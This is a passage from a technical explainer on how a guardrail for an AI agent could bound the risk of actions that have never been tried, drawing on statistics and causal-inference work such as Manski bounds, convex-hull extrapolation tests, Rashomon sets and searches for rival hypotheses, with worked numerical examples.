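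The failure rate of five out of five applies only to this simulation, in which Kraus deliberately made heat and moisture almost inseparable. Some of the error came from noise in the measurements rather than from confusing heat with moisture. The noise distorted four of the five chamber models' estimates of how damage develops, so they underestimated the damage in the new climate by 23% to 29%.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

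Machine-learning researchers often call this problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies scored almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

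The researchers then tested the copies on altered images. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so some copies got about 15% right and others about 25%. Accuracy on the standard test did not predict which copies would do better. The spread was much smaller, at 0.3 points, on images with altered brightness. On new photographs of objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on standard images of the same kinds of object. The copies differed because the standard test had no examples that would favour one over another. That reason does not depend on the age of the model, although these 2020 results don't measure the accuracy of current systems.

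D'Amour and colleagues also give a simple example from epidemiology that leads directly to a question about an action. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. Take two hypotheses that both give a rate of 0.2:

- Long infection: β = 0.3 and D = 10 days.
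- Short infection: β = 0.7 and D = 2 days.

If nobody intervenes, 30% of the population will be infected at the peak under the first hypothesis and 4.5% under the second. If a government cuts transmission by 30%, the growth rate under the first hypothesis falls to 0.21 − 0.1 = 0.11, so the epidemic keeps growing. Under the second, it falls to 0.49 − 0.5 = −0.01, so the epidemic starts to shrink. A government that considers only the second hypothesis would expect these measures to be enough. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using other data, such as how long patients carry the virus.

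Later work partly supports the use of ordinary tests. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many kinds of model and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also had higher accuracy on data from new sources. The relationship was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from new hospitals. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a standard test can show that a model with 80% accuracy is likely to do better elsewhere than one with 60%, but it can't distinguish between models that all score 75.9%. Models that tie exactly can still perform very differently on new data, as the coloured-digit networks described earlier did.

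### From failed predictions to missing rivals

The published failure rates could be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a surprising failure than a confirmation, and a benchmark that every model passes attracts little attention. They could also be too low. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues note that they could include only questions for which someone had combined both kinds of study, and researchers may have refused to combine them when the results looked too different.

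Many of the failures involve a new population rather than a new action. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting the pressure inside the eye. The scores did about equally well for British patients but varied widely for others, and a score's performance in the first group was only weakly related to its performance in the second. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended CAST's finding of harm to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that flecainide harms them. A guardrail has to deal with both new actions and new populations, but a system could have the right causal explanation and still fail in a new population because it misjudges how common some characteristic is there.

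Even when a model wrongly predicts the result of a new action, the cause may be noise, a small sample or a formula that was never quite right. A wrong prediction may still lead to the right decision.

The most relevant figure probably comes from the drug comparisons. For 30 of the 346 questions (8.7%), the non-randomised studies made the drug look better than the trials did, by a statistically significant margin. Errors in this direction could lead a guardrail to approve something it should block. Chance alone would account for about nine of the 30, and others will have gone undetected because the studies were small. The figure doesn't show how often the drug was harmful, or whether the people who made the estimates had overlooked a rival explanation.

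None of these studies measures how often an unrepresented rival leads to a wrong decision. Measuring that would require starting from a set of proposed actions rather than from known failures. Researchers could take every trial of a certain kind from a public register before anyone knew the results, and collect the passive records available at that point. They would give these records to the guardrail, save its hypotheses and risk estimate, and run the usual checks of fit. A separate team would list rival hypotheses that fit the same records about as well, and record what each predicted for the trial.

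When the results came in, the researchers would count the cases in which the checks had raised no alarm, the guardrail had made the wrong decision, and a rival on the second team's list had predicted the result but none of the guardrail's own hypotheses had. They would divide this count by the number of all proposed actions to get the rate. The second team would have to finish its list before the trial ended, because people can usually construct a hypothesis in hindsight that fits both the old records and the new result. Almost every failure would then seem to come from a missing rival. The count would still be a minimum, because it would leave out rivals that neither the guardrail nor the team had thought of.

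Such a study would need many cases. If the true rate were 5%, 300 trials would produce about 15 failures and narrow the estimate only to between roughly 3% and 8%. Even with no failures in 300 trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which may be too high for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. Simulations like the one by Kraus are easier to run. Researchers could deliberately delete the true hypothesis from the candidates and count how often the guardrail then approved a harmful action. That would measure the danger when the true hypothesis is missing, but real cases are needed to estimate how often that happens.

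## When can past data say anything about an untried action?

Records put firm limits on the risk of an action only to the extent that people have already taken it. If nobody has, the records are consistent with any risk from 0 to 100%, and narrowing that range requires assumptions. Simple checks can at least show that a proposed action is very different from those in the records, even if nobody has thought of a rival hypothesis.

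### A bound that needs almost no assumptions

The economist Charles Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, derived these limits. Divide past occasions into those on which the operators took action *a* and those on which they did not. The records show how often harm occurred on the occasions when they took it. They do not show what the action would have done on the others, where it might have caused harm every time or never. The risk of always taking the action therefore satisfies

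P(harm and a) ≤ P(harm | do(a)) ≤ P(harm and a) + 1 − P(a).

Suppose the operators took the action 90% of the time and harm occurred in 1% of those cases. The lower limit is 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%, and the upper limit is 0.9% + 10% = 10.9%. The upper limit is the true risk if the action would have caused harm every time the operators held back. Skilled operators try to hold back when the action would cause harm, so an agent that took it every time would lose the benefit of their judgement. If nobody has ever taken the action, P(a) is 0 and the range is 0 to 100%.

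The width of the range is always 1 − P(a), as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out. A guardrail that relied on this bound alone could approve very little. With a harm rate of 1% and a 5% threshold, it could approve the action only if operators already took it at least about 96% of the time. The bound also needs an outcome with a known minimum and maximum, such as harm or no harm. If the outcome is a financial loss with no ceiling, the records put no upper limit on the average loss, even for a common action.

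A guardrail that compares acting with abstaining does no better. If the operators always did one or the other, the range for acting is as wide as the share of occasions when they abstained, and the range for abstaining is as wide as the share when they acted. These shares add up to 100%, so the range for the difference in risk is always 100 percentage points wide, and it always includes zero. Without further assumptions, no one can tell from a log whether acting is riskier than abstaining.

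Even this bound requires some assumptions. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) lists consistency as one, meaning that the recorded outcome for people who received a treatment is the outcome the treatment would give them. Future occasions must also resemble past ones.

The bound is more useful for a new policy that consists mostly of familiar decisions. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies it to new ways of matching reviewers with papers. Where past assignments provide no evidence about a match, the method fills in the lowest score the review form allows, then the highest. If 5% of an agent's decisions are unprecedented and the records give an accurate risk for the rest, the range for the whole policy is five percentage points wide, although it is still 0 to 100% for each unprecedented decision.

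### What each assumption adds

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. For the two-variable example, this gives the following risks of harm:

| Assumption | Set X to 3 | Set X to −3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Raising X never lowers Y | 2.2% to almost 100% | 0 to 2.4% |
| X varies on its own and causes Y (A) | 75% | almost 0 |
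| Y varies on its own and causes X (B) | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The second row assumes that raising X never lowers Y. This assumption, called monotone treatment response, can narrow the range even for an action nobody has taken. In about 2.2% of readings, Y was above 2 while X was below 3. Y would still have been above 2 in those cases if X had been 3, so the risk at X = 3 is at least 2.2%. For X = −3, the assumption sets an upper limit on the risk, because almost every reading has X above −3 and lowering X cannot push Y over the threshold. A guardrail could therefore approve an untried action because it is milder than nearly everything in the records.

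We cannot confirm this assumption from the log. Suppose a hidden controller sets X to suit the conditions, and forcing X away from that value in either direction raises Y. If nobody interfered while the log was recorded, this hypothesis can fit it as well as A and B do. But if the hypothesis is true, setting X to −3 could be one of the most dangerous actions available.

### How often people took comparable actions

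Most methods of estimating an action's effect require overlap, meaning that people must sometimes have taken the action in every kind of situation where the agent would act. If doctors never gave a drug to patients with kidney disease, their records contain no direct evidence about its effect on such patients, however many others received it. Manski's limits do not need overlap, and *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) notes that they hold even if no two cases share the same characteristics. But they become very wide when the action is rare.

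The amount of overlap needed depends on the size of the risk to be ruled out. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 5% takes 59 comparable cases without harm, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If one case resulted in harm, it takes 93 cases in total. If people took the action in one of every thousand comparable situations, finding 59 cases takes about 59,000 records. This calculation assumes that the cases are comparable, which is the unconfoundedness assumption described earlier.

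Close matches are rare when cases must match on many characteristics. A log might contain many old patients, many with kidney disease and many who took the drug, but no old patients with kidney disease who took it.

### Measuring distance from the records

King and Zeng developed two tests for cases like these in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006). The tests require only the proposed action, its circumstances, and the actions and circumstances of past cases. They need no data on outcomes and no rival model, unlike the separation cost described earlier, which compares two specific models.

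One test is whether the proposal lies inside the convex hull of the records. Each record is treated as a point with one coordinate per variable. With two variables, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A prediction is an interpolation if it falls inside the hull and an extrapolation otherwise. With many variables the hull is too complicated to compute, but King and Zeng found a way to test a point without computing it. A point is inside the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the records, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Standard software can check within seconds whether such weights exist.

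The other test measures the distance between the proposal and each record, because a hull can have large empty areas inside it. For each variable, it divides the difference between the two by the variable's range in the data, and averages the results. A distance of 0.3 means that they differ, on average, by 30% of a variable's range. King and Zeng count a record as nearby if this distance is less than roughly the average distance between pairs of records.

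They applied both tests to the question of how changes in democracy affect a country. Their data covered 5,814 cases, each a country in a particular year. They asked what would have happened if each full democracy had been an autocracy, and vice versa. Only 28% of these hypothetical cases were inside the hull. The records included autocracies similar to Poland in 1990, but none similar to Canada in 1996.

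King and Zeng also proved that distance allows models to disagree. Suppose two models, g₁ and g₂, give the same prediction at a central point x* of the data, and their slopes are never steeper than L₁ and L₂. Moving away from x* can change each prediction by at most its maximum slope times the distance, so

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − x*|.

A and B reach this limit. Their predictions for the mean of Y agree at X = 0 and have slopes of 0.8 and 0, so they differ by 2.4 at X = 3.

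The proof gives only the maximum difference between models' predictions, so models can still agree about a distant action. A short distance does not guarantee agreement either, because the proof assumes that the models agree at the centre of the data, and causal hypotheses that fit the same records may not agree there. In the drug example from the earlier discussion of the causal hierarchy theorem, the two hypotheses made very different predictions about treating everyone, although doctors had prescribed the drug many times. Neither test would flag such a familiar treatment. King and Zeng say that analysts still have to deal separately with missing common causes, so passing their tests does not rule out a rival hypothesis of this kind.

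### Two models of UN peacekeeping

*When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) used the tests to re-examine Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis's study of 124 civil wars since the Second World War. The study found that large UN operations, which combined peacekeeping with tasks such as overseeing elections, greatly improved the chances of peace. After adjusting for other characteristics of the wars, it estimated that the odds of success were 23 times higher with such an operation than without one.

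This conclusion depends on what would have happened if the UN had stayed out of the wars where it ran these operations and had intervened in the others. None of these hypothetical cases was inside the convex hull of the observed data, and an average of only 1.3% of the records were near each one. The UN had run just seven such operations, all in wars that had ended with a signed treaty, while only about a fifth of the other wars had a treaty.

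King and Zeng then added one term to the original model to let the effect of an operation depend on how long the war had lasted. This raised the pseudo-R², a common measure of fit, from 0.423 to 0.433. For the wars as they happened, the two models gave nearly the same predictions in all but six cases. For the hypothetical cases, their predictions were almost unrelated. Where the original model gave a 50% chance of success, the new one could give almost anything from 0 to 100%.

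The models also led to opposite advice about short wars. In the original model, UN operations helped most in the shortest wars, but in the new one they made hardly any difference there. A test of the added term favoured the new model (p = 0.001), but by the log-likelihoods King and Zeng report, the data are only about twice as probable under it. King and Zeng do not prefer either model, since neither theory nor the data could settle the choice.

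In this case, the tests revealed a problem before anyone had written down the second model. The second model then showed how serious the problem was.

### When almost everything is far away

Sambanis, who co-wrote the peacekeeping study, objected that the tests are too strict for many datasets in political science. In *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, Sambanis and Michaelides (2008) ran simulations with no risk of extrapolation bias, and the tests often indicated a risk anyway. These false alarms became more common as the number of records fell relative to the number of variables.

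King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that Sambanis and Michaelides had assumed knowledge that researchers rarely have. These critics counted a case as safe if it was possible in the population from which the data came, even if nothing similar was in the sample. Suppose a count could in principle be any whole number, and its recorded values are 0, 1 and 3. A value of 200 is possible, but the records provide almost no information about it. King and Zeng also responded that alarms increase with the number of variables because the records really are farther apart. Dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals gives 10¹⁰ combinations, so a thousand records leave nearly all of them empty.

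The reply is convincing about what the records contain, but a guardrail that raises an alarm at nearly every proposal does not help to separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. With 1,000 records of independent, continuous variables, a new case from the same source has a 99.8% chance of being within the recorded range of any one variable. Its chance of being within the range of all of them is 98% with ten variables, 82% with a hundred and 14% with a thousand. The hull is a stricter test, since it also excludes unusual combinations of values.

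Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about a hundred variables, a new case almost never falls inside the convex hull of the past data. Image classifiers still label many new images correctly, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure for these classifiers.

Using fewer variables makes the tests informative again, but the result then depends on which ones the designers keep. Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, mention that chemists often use catalyst in a fixed proportion to the reactant. Suppose past experiments used between 1 and 4 grams of reactant and always a tenth as much catalyst. Someone now proposes 1 gram of reactant with 0.4 grams of catalyst:

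- If the records list only the catalyst, the proposal matches past experiments exactly.
- If they list both amounts, it is outside the hull and at a distance of 0.5 from every past experiment.
- If they list the reactant and the ratio of catalyst to reactant, the distance is undefined, because the ratio has never varied and the formula divides by its range.

The two-variable log has the same problem. If it has a column for whether someone set X by hand, every intervention is outside the hull, even setting X to 1, even though values near 1 are common in the log.

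Extra variables can also hide an important difference, because the distance is an average. If a proposal matches a record on 99 variables and differs on the last by the full range of the data, the distance is only 0.01. In the democracy data, King and Zeng counted anything within about 0.1 as nearby. A command to delete a test database and one to delete the live database could be that close. King and Zeng say researchers must choose the variables before using the tests. For a guardrail, someone must therefore know in advance which features of an action could cause harm, but a missing rival hypothesis may involve a feature that nobody thought to include.

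### Assumptions that connect old data to new actions

Past data can be informative about an untried action if the action works through something that has already varied. Suppose a dam operator is considering opening a gate for the first time, and engineers calculate that this would raise the river to a certain level. Rain has raised it to that level on 400 days, and the town downstream flooded on four of them. Manski's range for the risk of a flood if the gate is opened is 0 to 100%. But if the gate affects the town only through the river's level, and a given level is equally dangerous whatever caused it, the estimated risk is 1%.

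This estimate relies on stable mechanisms, meaning that the rest of the system keeps working as before when someone intervenes. That can change without any sign in the old records. If residents come to believe that the operator controls the river, they may stop putting up flood barriers, much as people in Lucas's critique respond to a new economic policy. Analysts can compare older and newer records to see whether a mechanism has been stable so far, but not to see how the first opening of the gate will affect it.

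Yao and colleagues use a shared pathway in climate emulators, which are neural networks that learn to imitate a slower simulation or a historical record. Carbon dioxide levels and sea-surface temperatures rose together in the past, so an emulator can reproduce history while attributing too much of the warming to its carbon dioxide input. Holding carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while keeping the historical sea temperatures creates a new combination of inputs, although each is within its past range. Given that combination, such an emulator removes too much of the warming over land.

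Their method, ReRoute, fixes the emulator's carbon dioxide input at a reference value, so the network can no longer use it to explain changes. It then adds the immediate effect of the actual concentration, which comes from known physics:

prediction = G(state, reference CO₂, other inputs) + Γ(reference CO₂, actual CO₂).

Yao and colleagues continue training the network, G, on the original data so that it adjusts to the new arrangement. To simulate a different concentration, they change only the input to the known effect, Γ, and G predicts the later consequences.

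In simulations where carbon dioxide varied independently of sea temperature, ReRoute reduced the overall climate error by 32%, from 0.1135 to 0.0775. When carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, the error fell by 18%. When carbon dioxide stayed constant while sea temperatures followed their historical course, ReRoute did slightly worse than the original emulator (0.0330 against 0.0311). A version trained on real weather records preserved much more of the warming when carbon dioxide was held at its 1940 level. This is a plausible improvement, but there are no observations of such a world to check it against.

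Yao and colleagues also prove that passive data and a known pathway can determine the result of an intervention, and they checked the core of the proof by computer. The theorem relies on four main assumptions, and each could be false without any sign in past data:

- **Every direct effect of the action is known.** Water from the gate might also wash away the foundations of a bridge. If nobody has opened the gate, the records contain no trace of this second pathway.
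- **The direct effect is the same size in all conditions.** The gate might raise the river by 30 centimetres in most conditions but by a metre when ice blocks the channel. If the engineers based their figure on an ice-free river, records of past floods would not reveal the mistake.
- **Whatever drives the action in the records does not also affect the outcome in some other way.** If the town puts up barriers whenever heavy rain is forecast, past floods understate the danger of the same river level on a dry day. This is a form of the unconfoundedness assumption.
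- **The responses seen so far determine the response to the new action.** This holds automatically if the pathway has already taken the exact value that the action would produce often enough to have a positive probability. If the value is within the observed range but has never occurred exactly, it is enough to assume that the response changes smoothly. If the gate would raise the river higher than ever before, the data cannot verify the assumption. The water might reach the top of a flood wall that has worked perfectly at every level so far.

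The method could still be useful if the known pathway is slightly wrong, but Yao and colleagues list the need for nearly exact knowledge of it as a limitation. Guardrail designers could reduce the danger by stating these assumptions with each estimate and reporting how the estimate changes without them. For the dam, dropping the assumption that river level is the only pathway widens the range back to 0 to 100%, so the 1% estimate depends entirely on what the engineers know about the gate.

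## Can a missing rival be found by searching for it?

A system can often find a missing rival by searching for it, using only the data it already has. But an unrestricted search finds an alarming rival for every action, even a harmless one, so the result depends on which hypotheses the designers allow.

### The most harmful hypothesis that still fits

Ordinary fitting looks for the hypothesis that fits the data best. A guardrail could instead look at all the hypotheses that fit about as well and pick the one that predicts the most harm from the proposed action:

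maximise P(harm | do(action), h) over hypotheses h, subject to ln P(data | h) ≥ L − m.

Here L is the best log-likelihood that any hypothesis achieves, and the margin m is how much fit the search may give up. If a system holds only B but can express A, a search about setting X to 3 will return A and a risk of 75%, even with a margin of zero, because A and B fit every log equally well. The credible-set bound is a search of this kind that also takes the prior into account. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a search for a cautious but plausible hypothesis.

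Searching for hypotheses that predict harm from a proposed action can find rivals that a sampler missed or that started with too little prior weight, but only if the hypothesis class can express them.

### Refitting a model to a chosen prediction

Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2012), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, developed a search like this for models of the chemistry inside cells. Such models can have tens or hundreds of unknown parameters, too many to sample densely, so a sample can easily miss values that fit the data but give unusual predictions.

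Their method, the prediction profile likelihood, starts from the prediction. The modeller chooses a value z, refits all the parameters to the data on the condition that the model predicts z, and records how good the fit is:

PPL(z) = the highest ln P(data | θ) among parameters θ for which the model predicts z.

Repeating this for other values of z produces a curve. The data are compatible with every z where the curve is within the margin of its peak. A margin of 1.92 gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. If z is the probability of harm, the top of the interval solves the search problem.

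Suppose A has the right structure but nobody knows its slope, and the slope that fits best is 0.8. With 100 readings, the steepest slope within the margin is about 0.92, which puts the risk of setting X to 3 at 90%. With 10,000 readings, the steepest slope is 0.81 and the risk is 77%. More data therefore bring the worst-case risk closer to the true risk of 75%.

In other cases the curve is flat. Kreutz and colleagues simulated a reaction in which one substance turns into a second and the second into a third, and only the third is measurable. Eleven measurements over 100 units of time put limits on all three amounts. When all eleven fell within the first 20 units, the data no longer showed the level at which the third substance settles, and any large amount of the first substance fitted about equally well. A modeller can tell from a flat curve like this that the data don't determine the prediction,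 even without having thought of a particular rival. *Profile-Wise Analysis* later applies the same principle in a workflow that carries uncertainty about parameters through to the model's predictions.

These methods vary the parameters within one set of equations. In B's equations, X has no effect on Y whatever the parameters are, so the methods would give a narrow interval around 2.3%. To find A, the modeller has to apply them to a larger model that includes both A and B. The methods also need an optimiser that reliably finds the best fit. If the optimiser stops at a worse fit, a dangerous prediction will seem less compatible with the data than it is.

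### Sets of near-optimal models

In statistics, a Rashomon set is a collection of models that fit about equally well, named after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as all the models in a class whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model. They then look for the lowest and highest values of some quantity across the set, mainly how heavily a model relies on a particular variable. They note that the same approach can bound the risk that well-fitting models assign to a particular case.

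They applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, so they asked how much any model could rely on race and sex while still predicting COMPAS scores fairly accurately. They had to assume that their class contained an accurate model that relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did, but they didn't have to assume that it contained COMPAS itself. A guardrail could make a similar assumption, weaker than realizability, that at least one well-fitting hypothesis in its class gives roughly the right risk for the proposed action, even if that hypothesis is wrong about other things.

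The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes methods that list the whole set from methods that find only its extremes. A guardrail needs only one extreme, the highest risk. But according to *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), methods that find only extremes work just for particular properties and particular classes of model, such as linear models. Fisher and colleagues left the problem open for neural networks.

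Listing rival models has become much faster for decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no questions. There are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees with 20 features and up to four questions in a row. The algorithm in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) avoids examining most of them. For each possible first question, it quickly estimates how well a tree starting with that question could perform. If the estimated performance is too low, it drops the question. Otherwise, it repeats the process on each branch.

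The algorithm found, on average, more than 98% of the near-optimal trees on every dataset that had an exact list for comparison. On one dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, while an exact method took nearly 35 hours. Refitting a tree many times to random resamples of the data, a common way to get a variety of models, found either none or only a small fraction of the near-optimal trees on four large datasets.

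A search that finds 98% of the trees can still miss the most alarming one. The trees also use yes-or-no splits, so numerical readings first have to be divided at a few cut-off points. In the two-variable example, A's risk passes 5% at about X = 1.27, and a tree with cut-offs only at 1 and 2 could not place that boundary accurately. *ArborEnum* (2026) introduces a way to list near-optimal trees without coarse cut-offs.

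A more basic limitation for a guardrail is that these models predict one recorded quantity from others, and A and B give identical predictions of that kind. A list of every accurate predictor of Y from X would have a single entry for both. To find a rival that makes a different prediction about an action, the search has to cover causal hypotheses.

### Reversing arrows one at a time

A simple procedure can list every equivalent of a causal graph without hidden causes. As noted earlier, reversing an arrow keeps a graph in its class only if the arrow is "covered", meaning that the variables at its two ends have the same other causes. Chickering (1995), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, proved that a series of such reversals connects any two equivalent graphs, with one reversal for each arrow that differs. A program can therefore start with any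 graph in the class, reverse each covered arrow separately, and repeat this with every new graph until no more appear.

An example from O'Donnell and colleagues has rain wetting both a lawn and a newspaper:

- Start with lawn ← rain → newspaper. Both arrows are covered, because rain has no causes in the graph and each of the others has only rain.
- Reversing the first arrow gives lawn → rain → newspaper. The arrow to the newspaper is no longer covered, because rain now has a cause that the newspaper lacks.
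- Going back and reversing the other arrow gives lawn ← rain ← newspaper, and then there are no more graphs to find.

The three graphs fit the same records but disagree about whether wetting the newspaper would make it rain.

In the two-variable example, a system that held only B could find its missing rival, A, almost instantly, because the search takes one step. B has a single arrow, from Y to X, and neither variable has any other cause, so the arrow is covered. Reversing it and refitting the coefficients gives A, and the estimated risk of setting X to 3 rises from 2.3% to 75%.

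Chickering's proof also shows that equivalent graphs have the same number of parameters. They therefore get the same score from several standard measures that balance fit against complexity, including the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. If simplicity is measured this way, preferring the simpler model gives no reason to discard A.

Some equivalence classes are so large that listing every member is impractical, though a guardrail can often list just the possible effects of the proposed action. A larger limitation is that the method only rearranges arrows between recorded variables, so it will never add a hidden common cause.

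### Why ordinary ensembles agree

With neural networks, a common way to look for alternatives is to train several copies, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and check whether their predictions match. But the copies share the same data and training method, and that method usually favours the simplest pattern that works. If cows always appear on grass and camels on sand in the training images, all the copies may learn to recognise the background and so label a cow in the desert as a camel.

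Suppose training produces a background detector 99 times out of 100. Ten copies will then all be background detectors about 90% of the time, so their agreement shows a shared tendency and is little evidence that they are right.

Networks can also converge when they adapt to new data. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that adjust to unlabelled new images by making their predictions more confident. Five runs of one method reached nearly the same score on this objective (0.241 to 0.249, where lower is better), but their accuracy ranged from 33% to 45%. The run with the best score was 34.6% accurate. Shamsi and colleagues found that copies adapting independently tended to follow similar paths, and adding a penalty for similarity improved on averaging them.

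### Training models to disagree

Another approach is to make the models disagree. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must give the correct labels on the training data. On a second, unlabelled set of images, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence. If one head uses the background, another can meet both requirements by using the animal. Labelling a few of the images on which the heads disagree most then shows which head to keep.

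They tested the method, DivDis, on photographs of birds in which every training image showed a water bird on water or a land bird on land. The test images also included mismatched backgrounds. These are the accuracies for whichever combination of bird and background each method handled worst:

| Method, with two models or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen using new labels | 36.0% |
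| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that the extra labels do not explain the improvement. Labels can help the system choose between two hypotheses only if it already has the right one.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train the models one after another, and the second must fit the training data while disagreeing with the first on new inputs. This is close to the search problem at the start of this section, with disagreement in place of harm. If the true labelling rule is one of the functions that fit the training data, the first model's error on new inputs cannot exceed its disagreement with whichever of those functions disagrees with it most.

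In one test, each digit always had its own colour in the training images but a random colour in the test images. Ordinary training gave 12.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of the two disagreeing models reached 90.2%. The gain was smaller on more natural data, with accuracy on the original bird photographs rising from 86.0% to 88.7%.

The choice of new inputs strongly affects accuracy. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the label depended on the photograph. Accuracy was 73.3% when the models had been trained to disagree on unlabelled images like those in the test, but 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other objects. Guessing would give 50%. In a guardrail, the new inputs would be the actions an agent might propose, so the designers would have to include the right kinds of action.

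A search may also find little disagreement because its method is poor. Researchers cannot maximise the number of disagreements directly by the usual gradual adjustments, so they optimise smoother substitutes. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proved that optimising existing substitutes perfectly can still miss the largest disagreement. The paper's replacement avoids this flaw in theory, and it found more disagreement than the older substitutes in almost 80% of the scenarios tested. Estimates made with the older methods therefore often understated how much disagreement was possible.

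### An alarming rival for every action

The main objection to searching for rivals is that an unrestricted search always succeeds. In the two-variable example, as the earlier discussion of larger models showed, a suitable hidden variable makes any effect of X on Y fit the log. Call this variable U and give it mean 0 and variance 1:

- X = aU + noise
- Y = bX + cU + noise

The effect of X on Y is b. To match the log, the covariance b + ac must be 0.8, and both variances must be 1. For example, b = 2 matches the log if a = 0.96 and c = −1.25, with noise variances of 0.0784 for X and 0.2375 for Y. Here the hidden variable pushes X and Y in opposite directions, which masks much of X's effect.

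Setting X to 3 breaks the link from U to X. Y then has a mean of 2 × 3 = 6 and a variance of 1.25² + 0.2375 = 1.8. The harm threshold of 2 is almost three standard deviations below the mean, so the risk of exceeding it is 99.9%. This hypothesis fits the log exactly as well as A and B do.

The same family of hypotheses also makes harmless-looking actions seem dangerous. When the effect b is very large, X and the hidden variable normally almost cancel each other out, and fixing X at any value stops the cancellation. If X is set to 0, the mean of Y stays at 0 but its variance becomes 1 − 1.6b + b², which grows without limit as b does. The risk is 6.8% when b is 2 and approaches 50% for very large b. For every setting of X, some hypothesis in this family gives a risk of nearly 50% or more. A guardrail that used the highest of these risks would block every setting, so it couldn't distinguish dangerous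 settings from safe ones.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general version of this point in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit all the observations but imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

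A grue-like rival is easy to construct for any untried action. One such hypothesis is that B holds except that Y jumps to 10 the first time someone sets X by hand. Nobody has done that, so the hypothesis fits the log perfectly, and it predicts that setting X by hand is certain to cause harm. Another is that Y will jump to 10 tomorrow unless someone sets X to 3, which makes doing nothing look dangerous too. Comparing the action with abstaining does not solve the problem, since the search can find a rival that predicts disaster for either choice.

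Methods that train for disagreement face the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues point out that a second head could match the first on the training data and give the opposite answer on every new input. Both heads would then rely on the same features, which is why DivDis trains them to make independent predictions rather than opposite ones. Pagliardini and colleagues likewise warn that their method fails if telling new inputs from old ones is easier than learning a different feature.

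### What can rule out the excess rivals

Most people would reject the grue-like hypotheses because of their arbitrary exceptions. A prior that favours short descriptions also penalises them, because each exception lengthens the description. A search that counts the prior as part of the fit would therefore discard them but keep A, which takes about as long to describe as B.

Goodman replied that simplicity depends on the language. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green), would need to mention the date to define green. So when designers choose a language, they implicitly judge which patterns are likely to continue. Their judgement may be reasonable, but they can't confirm it from the log.

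Simplicity is less helpful with hidden causes, which are often real. In the earlier drug example, the correct hypothesis was the more complicated one involving blood pressure, not the simple one that the drug explained the whole difference in survival. Automatic penalties for complexity can also mislead here. The hidden-cause model has five parameters and A has three, so the Bayesian information criterion divides the hidden-cause model's odds relative to A by the number of readings. Yet the readings aren't evidence against a hidden cause, because both models can produce exactly the same distributions.

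Knowledge of the mechanism can do more. The highest risks that a search finds in the two-variable example depend on which hypotheses it may use:

| Hypotheses allowed | Set X to 0 | Set X to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B only | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| A and B | 2.3% | 75% |
| A, B and any hidden common cause | almost 50% | 99.9% |
| A, B and hidden causes that explain at most half the variance of X | 2.3% | 99.5% |
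| A, B and any hidden cause, if raising X by 1 raises Y by between 0 and 1 | 2.3% | 94% |

Either of the restrictions in the last two rows makes the search useful again, because the search then allows X = 0 and blocks X = 3. An engineer might know the first restriction from the design of whatever controls X, or the second from physical limits on how strongly X can act. Neither restriction appears in the log, and if the one used is wrong, the search may again leave out the true hypothesis.

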